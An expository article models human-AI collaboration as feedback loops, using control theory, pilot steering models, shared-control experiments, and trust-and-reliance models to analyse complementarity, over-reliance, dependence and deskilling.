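# Human and AI systems as coupled feedback loops: models of joint performance and dependence

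## A person and an AI system in one feedback loop

When a person works with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, each changes what the other does next. A writer types an instruction, a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) returns a paragraph, and that paragraph changes what the writer types next. Engineers call this a feedback loop, in which a controller senses the result of its action and adjusts its next action accordingly. Control theory is the mathematics of such loops, and researchers have used it since the 1940s to describe people operating machines. With AI systems, it helps researchers work out when the pair does better than either would alone, which they call complementarity, and when the person relies on the system so much that the result or the person's own skill suffers.

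### The parts of a loop

The usual household example of a feedback loop is the thermostat, which Wiener also uses in *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book treating control in animals and machines as one subject. The dial sets the reference, the state to reach and hold, say 20 °C. A thermometer supplies the sensed state, say 16 °C. The error is the difference of 4 degrees, and the action is heating. An open window is a disturbance because it changes the temperature independently of the thermostat. The loop's behavior depends largely on gain, how strongly the controller responds to a given error, and delay, the time before a change in the room affects what the controller does.

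A simple example shows why gain and delay matter. Suppose a unit that can both heat and cool corrects a room toward 20 °C every ten minutes, each time shifting the temperature by the gain multiplied by the error. With a gain of 0.5, the room goes from 16 to 18, 19 and 19.5 °C. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots to 22, drops to 19, rises to 20.5 and then settles. With a gain of 2.5, it goes to 26, 11 and 33.5, and the swings keep growing. A loop is stable if it settles again after a disturbance instead of oscillating ever more widely or running away. This loop is stable for any gain between 0 and 2. Now suppose the unit works from a reading that is ten minutes old. A gain of 1.5 then takes the room through 22, 28, 25, 13 and 5.5 °C. The upper limit for a stable gain falls from 2 to 1, because a controller that responds late has to make smaller corrections. Wiener compares a badly designed thermostat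 with a neurological patient whose hand swings back and forth past the cigarette he is reaching for.

The controller can also be a person. Another of Wiener's examples is a railway signalman, who sets switches and signals with levers. Because a switch may freeze or snow may bend a signal arm, each device has a "telltale" in the tower that shows its actual position. The signalman must act on what the telltale shows, even if it differs from what he ordered.

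### Shared control, advice and supervision

For example, a writer might have to summarize a technical study in 600 words for readers outside the field, with a language model available. The state is the current draft. The reference is an accurate 600-word summary in plain language. If the draft is 750 words long and leaves two terms unexplained, the error is the 150 extra words and the two missing explanations. A disturbance might be a correction that the study's publisher issues while the summary is being written. There are three basic ways to put the writer and the model into this loop.

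| Arrangement | The writer | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control: both act on the text at once | Watches the sentence grow, compares it with the one she has in mind, types or deletes | Takes in the words so far, continues them in the direction its training favours, inserts a completion |
| Advice: the model proposes, the writer decides | Reads the draft and the proposals, compares both with her aim, accepts or rejects | Takes in the draft and the instruction, sets one against the other, lists edits |
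| Supervision: the model acts, the writer oversees | Reads the result at intervals, compares it with her aim, changes the instruction or takes over | Takes in the study and its own draft, checks length and content against the instruction, rewrites |

"Compares" only loosely describes what the model does in some of these cells. In a plain language model, training has built the goal into the function that picks the next words, and no separate part subtracts the draft from the goal. An assistant that counts 750 words in a draft and then shortens it does make an explicit comparison.

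Under shared control, the writer and the model are two controllers changing the same text. If their references differ, they can work against each other, as when the model lengthens passages that the writer cuts. When the model only gives advice, the text doesn't change until the writer accepts a suggestion, so the loop closes only through her. Under supervision, the model runs its own fast loop inside a slower one run by the writer.

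In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in when necessary, while a computer senses and acts. The approach came out of a problem with delay. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at varying levels of automation. An operator who steers an arm over a slow link sees every movement late and so must correct it cautiously. If a computer on the vehicle closes the fast feedback loop, the delay affects only the operator's instructions.

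In 1985, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* identified risks in advice, which looks like the safest of the three because the person makes the final decision. It analyzed a hypothetical expert system that asks the user for data and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. The user is responsible for the outcome, but in practice can only say yes or no. Woods saw a danger that users would either find grounds to reject every solution or accept every one because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for them. Telling good solutions from bad ones also takes expertise, and it was unclear to him how someone who mostly says yes or no would acquire or keep it. He concluded that the pair might do no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. Woods analyzed a design without studying users, but his proposed test, that the whole should outperform either element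 alone, has lasted.

### Seconds, weeks, years

The same writer and model are in a loop on several time scales at once, and a different quantity changes on each.

Over seconds, a writer's output in the loop is a control action, such as typing a word, accepting a completion or deleting a sentence. Over minutes to weeks, it is reliance, or how often she accepts the model's output or leaves the task to it. Trust, her expectation that the model will perform well, is distinct from reliance but contributes to it. If she looks up forty figures in a row and all are correct, she may not look up the forty-first. This is also a feedback loop, in which the sensed state is the model's record and the action is her decision whether to check. If she stops checking, she also stops finding out about errors, so greater reliance leaves her with less information about the model's record.

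Over months to years, the quantity is skill, which shows in her unaided performance, or how well she writes without the model. The delegation level, the share of tasks she hands over, links skill to the faster scales. Suppose she leaves most opening paragraphs to the model. She gets less practice, her own openings get worse, and the model becomes the better choice for still more of them. Unlike the thermostat's negative feedback, which opposes departures from the reference, this feedback reinforces each change, so the loop can run away. Whether it does depends on how fast skill fades and how strongly delegation responds, and equations are needed to work out the result. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, makes a similar distinction between failures in a single decision and the slow loss of skill.

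The slow loop also has too few sensors. The signalman had an indicator for every switch, but the writer can't see how well she would do without the model until she has to work without it.

### From Wiener to Bainbridge

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind supervisory control, reviews the field's history from 1940 to 1985 in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). According to Sheridan, the first models of people operating tanks and aircraft used the same kinds of equations that engineers already applied to machines. In 1965, Duane McRuer and colleagues observed that people adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in a fairly constant way. The crossover model of steering is based on this idea. People then began to control tasks through computers. Sheridan counts six stages, from doing the physical job by hand to one person overseeing several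 computer-run processes at once.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator those they could not think how to automate, along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new setting with few adjustments and bring the output smoothly to its target, whereas an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly "the refinements of gain and timing". A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore now be an inexperienced one, and may make the process oscillate when taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for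 more skill than average.

The same thing happens to knowledge. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they can recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Watching the process doesn't keep a person ready either. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

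Her remedy was for operators to practice, either on the real controls for a short period in each shift or on a simulator. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

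Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and some parts of the argument apply to language models better than others. A writer who reads every draft closely still exercises judgement, which an operator watching steady dials hardly does. But the writer does fit her remark that someone who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than someone who generates the actions himself, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". Later research has mostly extended her case. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, lists the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation gives better results when all is well and worse ones when it fails, and the "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to notice trouble and be able to take over.

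Around the time of Bainbridge's paper, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating person and machine as one joint cognitive system instead of two parts with an interface between them. Hollnagel defines a joint cognitive system as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which can control what it does. In their view, how the whole system performs matters more than how its parts interact.

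### The Schrills and Franke model

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) proposes describing a person and an AI system together as a set of feedback loops. In this model, every agent, human or artificial, has three functions. The input function builds up a picture of the situation, the reference function holds the goals and the procedures for judging the situation, and the output function acts. Each function can contain smaller loops. For example, a writing assistant may keep searching the web until it has enough material, show the user sample sentences to find out which tone she wants, or recheck a word in which it has low confidence.

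Person and machine are coupled inside each function, and for each Schrills and Franke define a quality that the coupling should have.

Input adequacy means that the person and the AI system together have enough information for the task, and that it is correct enough. In emergency care, an algorithm can predict a patient's needs from health data, while the staff know that this patient does not speak the language and will need more than the algorithm predicts. In the summary example, the model may have the full text of the study while only the writer knows about the publisher's correction.

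A person and an AI system have reference consonance when their goals and methods do not contradict each other, even if they are not identical. For example, a navigation system can use the length of a trip while the driver uses an arrival time, without conflict. But if a model is tuned for lively prose and the writer wants caution, the draft will go back and forth between them.

Output operativity exists when the person and the AI system can both act in a way that helps the task. Schrills and Franke give the example of a writing assistant that returns "style: 0.62", which gives the user nothing to act on. If it offers two alternative introductions instead, she can choose one and insert it immediately.

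A corrective loop regulates each quality. The person has a preferred level, and when the level she perceives falls short, she adds the missing document, restates the goal or asks for alternatives. Schrills and Franke distinguish the information actually present from what the person or system judges to be missing, and the judgement triggers the corrective action. For example, a writer who wrongly believes that the model has seen a correction will not supply it.

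Schrills and Franke offer their model as a conceptual framework and a design aid, "not as a fully validated predictive theory". They leave open whether the three qualities are independent of one another, whether they predict behaviour better than existing concepts do, and how to measure them. To support the model, they reinterpret earlier studies. For example, they say that programmers who open tests and add logs to make a code assistant's suggestions usable are restoring input adequacy. This is plausible, but it is a weak test of the model because an interpretation made after the fact is hard to get wrong. The model also assigns no numbers to gain or delay, so it can serve as a checklist of places where a coupling can fail, but it can't be used to determine whether a given loop will settle.

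### Over-reliance, dependence and deskilling

Over-reliance, dependence and deskilling are three different things that can go wrong on the human side, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Over-reliance is relying on the AI system when the person's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result. Parasuraman and Riley, in a widely used classification of how people handle automation, call it misuse and connect it with lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Dependence is the fall in performance when the AI system is no longer available, whatever the cause. Deskilling means that a person performs worse unaided than they would have if they had not been using AI.

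The last two fit into one line of algebra. Let A be performance with the system, U unaided performance now, and U* what unaided performance would have been had the person never used the system. Dependence is A − U and deskilling is U* − U, so that

A − U = (A − U*) + (U* − U).

Dependence is therefore the system's benefit, compared with never having used it, plus the deskilling. Either can cause a large drop in performance on the day the system fails. Invented scores out of 100 for three writers show how much dependence, benefit and deskilling can differ.

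| Writer | A | U | U* | Dependence | Deskilling | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert editor in a hurry, who accepts wrong figures she would have caught | 84 | 90 | 90 | none (−6) | 0 | yes |
| Careful writer working in a second language | 85 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 0 | no |
| Staff writer with a mediocre drafting tool, now no better than the tool | 75 | 75 | 85 | 0 | 10 | no |

The staff writer is the one to worry about in practice, because switching off her tool would not reveal her loss. Her score stays at 75, and only a comparison with colleagues who had kept drafting would show that she has lost ten points.

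As a real case of over-reliance, Schrills and Franke cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which users who had to commit to their own judgement or verify key evidence over-relied less than users who simply received an explanation. Years of lost practice cannot explain a difference between interfaces in one experiment. For dependence, Bainbridge reports a study in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Performance in the simulator drops without the autopilot, and the workload alone would explain the drop. Bainbridge's process operator shows deskilling without over-reliance. He is right each day to leave the plant to automatic controls that run it better than he could, but he still loses his skill at controlling it by hand.

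Using an AI system does not have to lead to deskilling. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gave some users of a language model feedback on what their recent use of it meant for their own practice. On a later test without the model, these users scored close to a control group that had worked without AI. This is a withdrawal test, which measures unaided performance after a period of assisted work and compares it with that of a group with a different history. The comparison group is essential because nobody can observe U* in a person who used the system.

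## Models of a person steering with machine help

Steering is the fastest of the three loops. A driver or pilot sees an error, moves the wheel or stick, and sees the effect within a second or so. McRuer and colleagues built the crossover model from measurements of people doing this. It describes the loop with two numbers: how strongly the person and vehicle together correct an error, and how long the correction is delayed. These are enough to work out what happens when a machine starts correcting the same error.

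### The crossover model

Because people adapt to whatever they are steering, the model describes the person and the vehicle together. Near a certain frequency, the combination behaves roughly like

Y_h · Y_p = (ω_c / s) · e^(−τs)

Here Y_h is the person's response to an error and Y_p is the vehicle's response to the controls. Dividing by s means accumulating over time, and e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds. The vehicle therefore moves toward the target at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds ago. If ω_c is 4 and τ is 0.2, the vehicle starts correcting a 1 cm error after 0.2 seconds, at 4 cm per second.

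The crossover frequency ω_c is therefore the gain of the whole loop. Its name comes from tests in which the error swings back and forth. Faster swings leave less time to correct, so the corrections are smaller. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, define ω_c as the frequency at which the response equals the error in size. At 4 radians per second (rad/s), a full swing takes about 1.6 seconds. The effective delay τ covers seeing, deciding and moving the muscles, plus any lag in the equipment. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical of a human pilot.

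*A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models* (McRuer and Jex, 1967) summarizes pilot models whose form and settings depend on the task. The formula shows which form the person's response takes with each vehicle. Her response multiplied by the vehicle's must equal ω_c / s, so she supplies whatever the vehicle's response lacks. If the stick becomes twice as sensitive, she halves her movements. The frequencies in the table come from curves that Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, fitted to earlier tracking experiments.

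| What the stick sets | What the person has to do | ω_c when the target moves at up to 1.5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Keep moving the stick for as long as the error lasts | 5.1 rad/s |
| Speed | Move the stick in proportion to the error | 4.5 rad/s |
| Acceleration | Respond to how fast the error is changing | 3.2 rad/s |

To measure ω_c and τ, experimenters ask a person to keep a marker on a moving target. On the classic display, the person sees only the error. The target's path is a sum of sine waves, which looks random to the person. Tohidi and Yildiz used seven waves, from 0.1 to 1.5 rad/s. Because the experimenter knows every component, they can pick each frequency out of the recordings and compare the amplitude of the vehicle's motion with that of the error. ω_c is the frequency at which the two amplitudes are equal.

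The lag determines the delay, τ. Accumulation always accounts for 90 degrees of the lag, a quarter of a cycle, and the delay accounts for the rest. If the response at 3 rad/s trails the error by 124 degrees, the delay accounts for 34 degrees, or 0.6 radians, so τ is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 seconds. The model doesn't explain all of the person's stick movement. Engineers call the rest the remnant and add it to the model as a separate signal. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* presents a system that continuously tracks the model's two numbers, a pilot's gain and delay, to detect problems between people and machines on the flight deck.

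### Phase margin

A steering loop becomes unstable when corrections arrive so late that they add to the error instead of removing it. If the error varies as a sine wave of frequency ω, the response trails it by 90 degrees because of the accumulation, and a delay of τ adds another ωτ radians, or 57.3 × ωτ degrees. Once the total lag reaches 180 degrees, the response is inverted, so each correction adds to the next swing.

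An upside-down response does no harm if it is smaller than the error, because the swings then die out. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes therefore require the ratio of response to error to fall to one before the lag reaches 180 degrees. That ratio is one at ω_c, so what matters is the lag there. The phase margin is how far that lag falls short of 180 degrees:

phase margin = 180° − 90° − 57.3° × ω_c τ = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c τ

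The phase margin reaches zero when ω_c τ is π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the loop is stable up to a gain of about 7.9 rad/s. Doubling the delay halves that limit, just as using the old reading halved the thermostat's limit.

### A helper that corrects the same error

The numbers in this example are invented. A person steering alone has an ω_c of 4 rad/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds. A machine helper then corrects the same error on the same vehicle, with the same delay. The two corrections add, and so do their gains. The last column shows how far the vehicle trails a target moving at a steady 1 cm per second. This distance is 1/ω_c cm, because the vehicle keeps pace only when ω_c times the error equals the target's speed.

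| Situation | Person's gain | Helper's gain | Phase margin | Distance behind target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 0 | 44° | 0.25 cm |
| Helper adds 2 | 4 | 2 | 21° | 0.17 cm |
| Helper adds 4 | 4 | 4 | −2° | none, unstable |
| Person gives up 2 | 2 | 2 | 44° | 0.25 cm |
| Someone removes the helper | 2 | 0 | 67° | 0.50 cm |
| Person readapts | 4 | 0 | 44° | 0.25 cm |

The weaker helper improves tracking but halves the margin. With the stronger one, the swings grow by about 5 percent every 0.8-second cycle, doubling in about ten seconds. Neither controller is badly designed, since each would have a comfortable margin of 44 degrees if it steered alone.

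The person can restore the margin by correcting less. The crossover model suggests that she will, since people adapt until the whole loop behaves well, although this assumes that she treats the helper as part of the vehicle. The pair then tracks slow targets no better than she did alone, and the only benefit is that she does half the correcting. If someone then removes the helper, she steers too gently for the vehicle alone, and the error on slow targets roughly doubles. She sees no oscillation to warn her, because the margin is now 67 degrees and the loop is steadier than at any earlier stage.

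This is dependence, and by the previous section's definition it is also deskilling, because she would have stayed within 0.25 cm if she had never used the helper. It is unusually mild and ends as soon as she raises her gain again, but the model does not predict how long she takes to do that.

Much of the trouble comes from the helper's delay, which is as long as the person's. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, a helper with a gain of 4 would leave a margin of about 48 degrees, slightly more than the person has alone, and would halve the distance behind the target. Sheridan and Verplank put the fast loop on board the undersea vehicle for the same reason.

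### Pilot-induced oscillation

When the control loop formed by a pilot and an aircraft loses its phase margin, the aircraft can start to oscillate, and the pilot's efforts to stop the oscillations keep them going. Tohidi and Yildiz describe these pilot-induced oscillations as the result of an abnormal coupling of pilot and aircraft, and note that people tend to correct with high gain when a task demands close attention.

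The last example shows why this can surprise a competent pilot. Suppose the pilot with a gain of 4 and a delay of 0.2 seconds changes to an aircraft whose control system adds another 0.15 seconds. Her margin falls from 44 to about 10 degrees, which is uncomfortable but stable. Raising her gain to 5 during a difficult landing would have left her 33 degrees in the old aircraft, but in the slower one the margin becomes about −10 degrees and the oscillation grows. She may have flown the slower aircraft many times before discovering this. In the model, the remedy is to correct less, but that is hard while the error is growing.

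According to the National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), the simplest aircraft-pilot oscillations occur when the pilot and the aircraft both behave as nearly linear elements with constant properties. They don't require a confused pilot or a broken part. In other cases, the aircraft changes in mid-flight. The crossover model is less useful for these cases because it describes a pilot who has already adapted to the aircraft.

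### Adaptive pilot models

Adaptive pilot models also describe how the pilot adapts. In Tohidi and Yildiz's model, a simulated pilot steers a vehicle whose properties it is not given in advance. The program calculates how an ideal loop with the crossover form would follow the same target, and uses the difference to adjust the pilot's gains until the actual loop matches the ideal one. Because each command takes effect after a delay, the pilot also uses its recent commands to predict where the vehicle will be when the next one takes effect. Tohidi and Yildiz prove that this process settles if the delay is short enough.

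They compared the simulated pilot with eleven students who tracked a target with a joystick. After 70 seconds, the vehicle's gain rose by half and it became slower to settle. The simulated pilot's track almost always stayed between the highest and lowest of the eleven human tracks, which is reasonable support for the model. Their statistical test is weaker evidence because it averages the difference between the simulated and human tracks over time, so positive and negative differences cancel. The mean difference was −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.032 to 0.019, for a target made of waves with an amplitude of 0.2. A simulated pilot that never touched the joystick could well have passed, since the target spends about as much time above the center as below it.

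The ideal loop they chose is also close to instability. It combines a crossover frequency of 4.5 rad/s from the older experiments with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the average for their own participants. By the formula above, that leaves a margin of only about 13 degrees. People with that much delay may correct more gently, but the slow target in this experiment would hardly have shown this.

An autopilot can adapt too, so the pilot has to adjust to a machine that is also adjusting. Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, note that several flight tests found unfavorable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers, and that such controllers are still uncommon in piloted aircraft. In their model, an inner loop contains a controller that adjusts to an aircraft whose dynamics are uncertain, and an outer loop contains a simulated pilot who adjusts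 to the aircraft and controller together. They prove that the errors stay bounded as long as the pilot's reaction delay is below some limit. Engineers can use the model to test an adaptive controller in simulation before a person flies with it, but a proof about a simulated pilot is little evidence of how quickly real pilots adapt.

### Two controllers on one wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine push on the same wheel or stick. The person feels the machine's push, so she can tell what it is doing without looking at a display, and she can override it by pushing harder. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) cites designs that help a drone operator avoid obstacles, keep a car in its lane or support a driver in a curve. In other designs, the machine changes the control input directly, without moving the wheel, and a person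 who disagrees has to switch it off.

Sharing a wheel works well as long as the person and the machine are steering toward the same target. If their targets differ, the vehicle settles somewhere in between. Suppose the person has a gain of 4 and the machine a gain of 2, and the machine's target is 3 cm to the right of hers. The vehicle settles 1 cm to the right of her target, where her push to the left cancels the machine's push to the right. If she has grown used to the machine and lowered her gain to 2 while the machine has a gain of 4, the vehicle settles 2 cm from her target. If the two are steering around opposite sides of an obstacle, settling in between means hitting it.

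Tracking error alone does not reveal this kind of conflict, because the vehicle may be steady and fairly close to the target while both controllers push hard against each other. A simple measure of conflict is the amount of force that cancels out. If the person pushes left with 5 newtons and the machine pushes right with 2, the wheel moves as though she alone had pushed left with 3, and her other 2 newtons only offset the machine's.

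A strong push from the machine corrects more when the person is inattentive, but she has to fight it when it is wrong, so the strength of the push is a compromise. One response is to vary the strength with how firmly she grips the control. Eraslan and colleagues cite a study by Smisek and colleagues that did this, in which users also had to deal with force disturbances and incorrect guidance.

### Pilots and autopilots

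Eraslan and colleagues left haptic control out of their own experiments because nobody had shown that it helps with severe faults. In an aircraft, the autopilot usually does everything until it can no longer cope, and then the pilot takes over. The researchers argue that this makes the transfer late and abrupt, which can lead to accidents. Their alternative depends on what they call capacity for maneuver, the unused part of a control surface's range. An elevator at 80 percent of its maximum deflection has 20 percent left.

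In the first experiment, fifteen people, one of them a professional pilot, used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft's nose on a moving target. An autopilot with fixed gains flew first. The aircraft then suddenly became more sluggish and developed a 0.2-second delay, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. The sound came immediately, after 5.5 seconds, or after 1.1 seconds, which was when a formula detected that the spare capacity was changing far more than in normal flight.

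| Takeover signal | Tracking error | Spare capacity | Jump in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot only | 478 | 8.92 | not reported |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 6.84 | 216 |
| Immediately | 354 | 6.80 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, from spare capacity | 348 | 7.06 | 26 |

Handing over at the moment the formula chose reduced the tracking error by 27 percent compared with leaving the autopilot in control. It was no better on this measure than handing over immediately, given standard errors of about 15. Simulations with a model pilot had predicted errors of 318 to 363 for the three takeover times, and the real participants did 6 to 11 percent worse.

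Control effort has to be read together with tracking error. In the spare capacity column, the failing autopilot had the most capacity left because it was not using the controls effectively.

The largest difference is in the last column, which compares tracking error in the ten seconds after the fault with error in the ten seconds before. The handover looks far smoother with the signal based on spare capacity than with either alternative, but participants who got the late signal took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so most of their ten seconds measure the autopilot's failure rather than the handover. In a version with a milder fault and only three participants, those with the late signal took over after 11 seconds, when the window had ended. The three jumps in error in that version were 196, 209 and 203, and the lowest was for the late signal.

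The experiment supports handing a badly changed aircraft to a person instead of leaving it to an autopilot with fixed gains. It does not show that pilots would notice the loss of spare capacity on their own, because the sound signaled when to act.

In the other experiment, ten of the same participants supervised an adaptive autopilot, which kept control of a simulated F-16 fighter throughout. The effectiveness of the aircraft's control surfaces dropped to 20 percent of normal and later to 15 percent. Each participant set one number, from 1 to 20, for how far the autopilot should stay from the limits of the controls. Staying farther from the limits meant following the commanded path less exactly. In the full design the pilot also estimates how severe the fault is, but in the experiment the software supplied that estimate, with an error of 0.2.

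With the participants' settings, the aircraft tracked its commands better and kept more capacity in reserve than under any of the autopilots alone. On a scale where 1 is the edge of the intended reserve, the average was 1.16 even without the severity estimate, compared with 0.92 for the adaptive autopilot. Eraslan and colleagues got the 1.16 by replaying the participants' settings in a simulation without the estimate, so the participants could not react to what the screen would have shown.

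The experiments did not include a comparison with a sensible constant setting. One autopilot used a constant setting of 50, but this was far outside the range open to the participants. The participants had learned in training which values worked best for single faults. An autopilot fixed at their average setting might have done as well, in which case the benefit would have come from the setting and not from the person's judgement during the flight. In both experiments, the person and the autopilot never moved the control surfaces at the same time, so their inputs could not conflict.

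### Where the steering models apply

These models describe practiced people in continuous tasks. *Virtual pilot* (Roncolini and Quaranta, 2023) defines its subject as the behavior of a trained human piloting a vehicle. MathWorks, whose engineering software includes the crossover model, warns that the model is valid only around the crossover frequency and does not cover sudden inputs such as a step. McRuer and Krendel use a separate model for a pilot's response to sudden changes.

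The crossover model also assumes that the person reacts to an error, but drivers can usually see the road ahead. In *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) had 44 people use a steering wheel to make an on-screen object follow a moving line in 40 one-minute trials. Four groups of eleven saw the line's path 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds ahead. Over the last five trials, the average error was 0.93 screen units without preview and 0.54, 0.44 and 0.46 with progressively longer previews. Not steering at all would have given an error of at least 0.96, so people without preview barely reduced the error. The three preview groups did not differ reliably from one another. The averages exclude trials in which the object went off the screen, 68 of 440 without preview and 18 of 440 with one second of preview, so the true benefit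 is probably larger.

Rabiee and colleagues fitted each person's steering with a two-part model, in which one part reacts to the error and the other acts on the target's path. In their equations, only the part that reacts to the error can make the loop unstable. A machine that shows the person the target's upcoming path can therefore improve tracking without reducing the phase margin, unlike a machine that corrects the same error in parallel with the person.

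Advice given in words is harder to model this way. Double correction can happen in writing too. If a draft is 150 words too long, and the writer and a language model each cut a different 150 words without seeing the other's cuts, the merged draft is 150 words too short. But length is one of the few properties of a draft that can be expressed as a number. Nobody can measure the error in a misleading paragraph or say what twice the correction would be, so the loop has no measurable gain. The delay also varies, since a writer may take two seconds over one suggestion and ten minutes over the next.

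Most importantly, a writer accepts or rejects the model's suggestions, whereas forces on a steering wheel add together. If she rejects a suggestion, it doesn't change the text, and if she accepts it, she may accept all of it, including the mistakes. How the draft turns out therefore depends mainly on which suggestions she accepts and whether she checks them first.

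## Models of trust and reliance, and their laboratory tests

A writer who accepts a suggestion without checking it is acting partly on trust, which depends on how earlier suggestions turned out. John Lee and Neville Moray measured how this kind of trust changes, using a simulated pasteurization plant that operators could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence, meaning how well they expected to do by hand.

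### Trust has inertia

Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, faults, even brief ones, affected trust over several trials instead of all at once, and trust took time to recover. Researchers call this slowness inertia.

In the second experiment, Lee predicted operators' use of three automatic controllers from each operator's trust, self-confidence and bias for or against automation. The prediction accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in use, and a third experiment with different faults gave similar results. Trust and self-confidence alone would explain less, because the biases came from the same operators' data.

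The simplest equation with inertia is

T(next) = T + a × (observed performance − T)

Here T is trust, expressed as the performance the person expects, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The thermostat follows the same equation, with room temperature in place of trust, the dial setting in place of observed performance, and a as the gain. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 75 percent. With a gain of 0.2, trust falls from 95 to 91, 87.8 and then 85.2, so about half of the gap remains after three trials.

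A low gain isn't necessarily a mistake. If a person judged a system only by its latest answer, her trust would jump between 0 and 100 even if the system never changed. A low gain averages out this noise, but it also makes her slower to notice a real change.

### From trust to reliance

Trust alone doesn't determine reliance, because an operator who distrusts an automatic controller may still use it if she distrusts her own skill more. Under a simple rule, she uses the automation whenever her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) adds a threshold to this rule. The operator switches to automatic control only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than the threshold, and to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than the threshold. Otherwise, she stays in her current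 mode.

In the invented example below, the operator knows that they score 80 by hand. The automation scores 95 until a fault lowers its score to 60. The gain is 0.2 and the threshold is 10.

| Trials since the fault | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control she uses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | +15.0 | Automatic |
| 1 | 88.0 | +8.0 | Automatic |
| 2 | 82.4 | +2.4 | Automatic |
| 3 | 77.9 | −2.1 | Automatic |
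| 4 | 74.3 | −5.7 | Automatic |
| 5 | 71.5 | −8.5 | Automatic |
| 6 | 69.2 | −10.8 | Manual |

She would have done better by hand from the first faulty trial. Inertia delays her switch to manual control until after the third trial, and the threshold delays it by another three. A smaller fault can be worse in the long run. If the automation fell only to 75, her trust would approach 75 and the difference would approach −5 without reaching the threshold. She would keep losing five points per trial unless a random change in her trust pushed the difference past the threshold.

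The same thing happens in reverse when someone repairs the automation. Her trust has to rise above 90 before she uses it again, which takes eight more trials if she can watch it working. Engineers call this hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its history as well as present conditions. The example also assumes that her manual skill stays at 80, though it may change over months.

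In Gao and Lee's full model, the operator first forms a belief about how capable the automation is. A clear display makes this belief more accurate. Trust then follows the belief, with inertia and some random variation, and self-confidence follows a similar belief about manual control. If the operator can't observe the automation while working by hand, her belief about its capability drifts back toward her initial belief.

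Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials over three days. In some blocks of trials, either the automatic or the manual controls developed faults that grew from trial to trial. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Because they chose several settings to fit these same data, the result shows that the model can reproduce the behavior, which is easier than predicting behavior in new data.

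Their checks on individual settings are more informative. In the condition with useful sound and manual faults first, the model accounted for 79 percent of the variance. Removing the inertia of trust reduced this only to 77 percent, but removing the threshold reduced it to 6 percent, because participants spent nearly all of a trial in one mode, while a model without a threshold keeps switching back and forth. The threshold therefore accounts for much more of the persistence of reliance in these data than slow-moving trust does. The mere inconvenience of changing modes could produce such a threshold.

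Gao and Lee also simulated what happens after automation recovers from a fault, and found that simulated operators returned to it sooner if they could see how well it was working while they controlled the plant by hand. An air traffic controller, for example, can watch a radar without acting on it, whereas a person has to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to judge it. Gao and Lee suggest that whether people can observe the automation without using it may explain why trust failed to recover fully in some experiments while people in others returned to the automation without delay.

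### Why trusted systems get fewer checks

Operators who distrust an automatic controller may never see it recover. With advice from an AI system, the more likely problem is that users who trust the system and stop checking its advice may never notice it getting worse.

Some evidence suggests that trust reduces checking. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. In process control experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray likewise found that operators with more trust in the automation monitored it less. These are associations, and causation could partly run the other way, since operators who monitor less may see fewer reasons for distrust. In either case, trusting operators would have less information.

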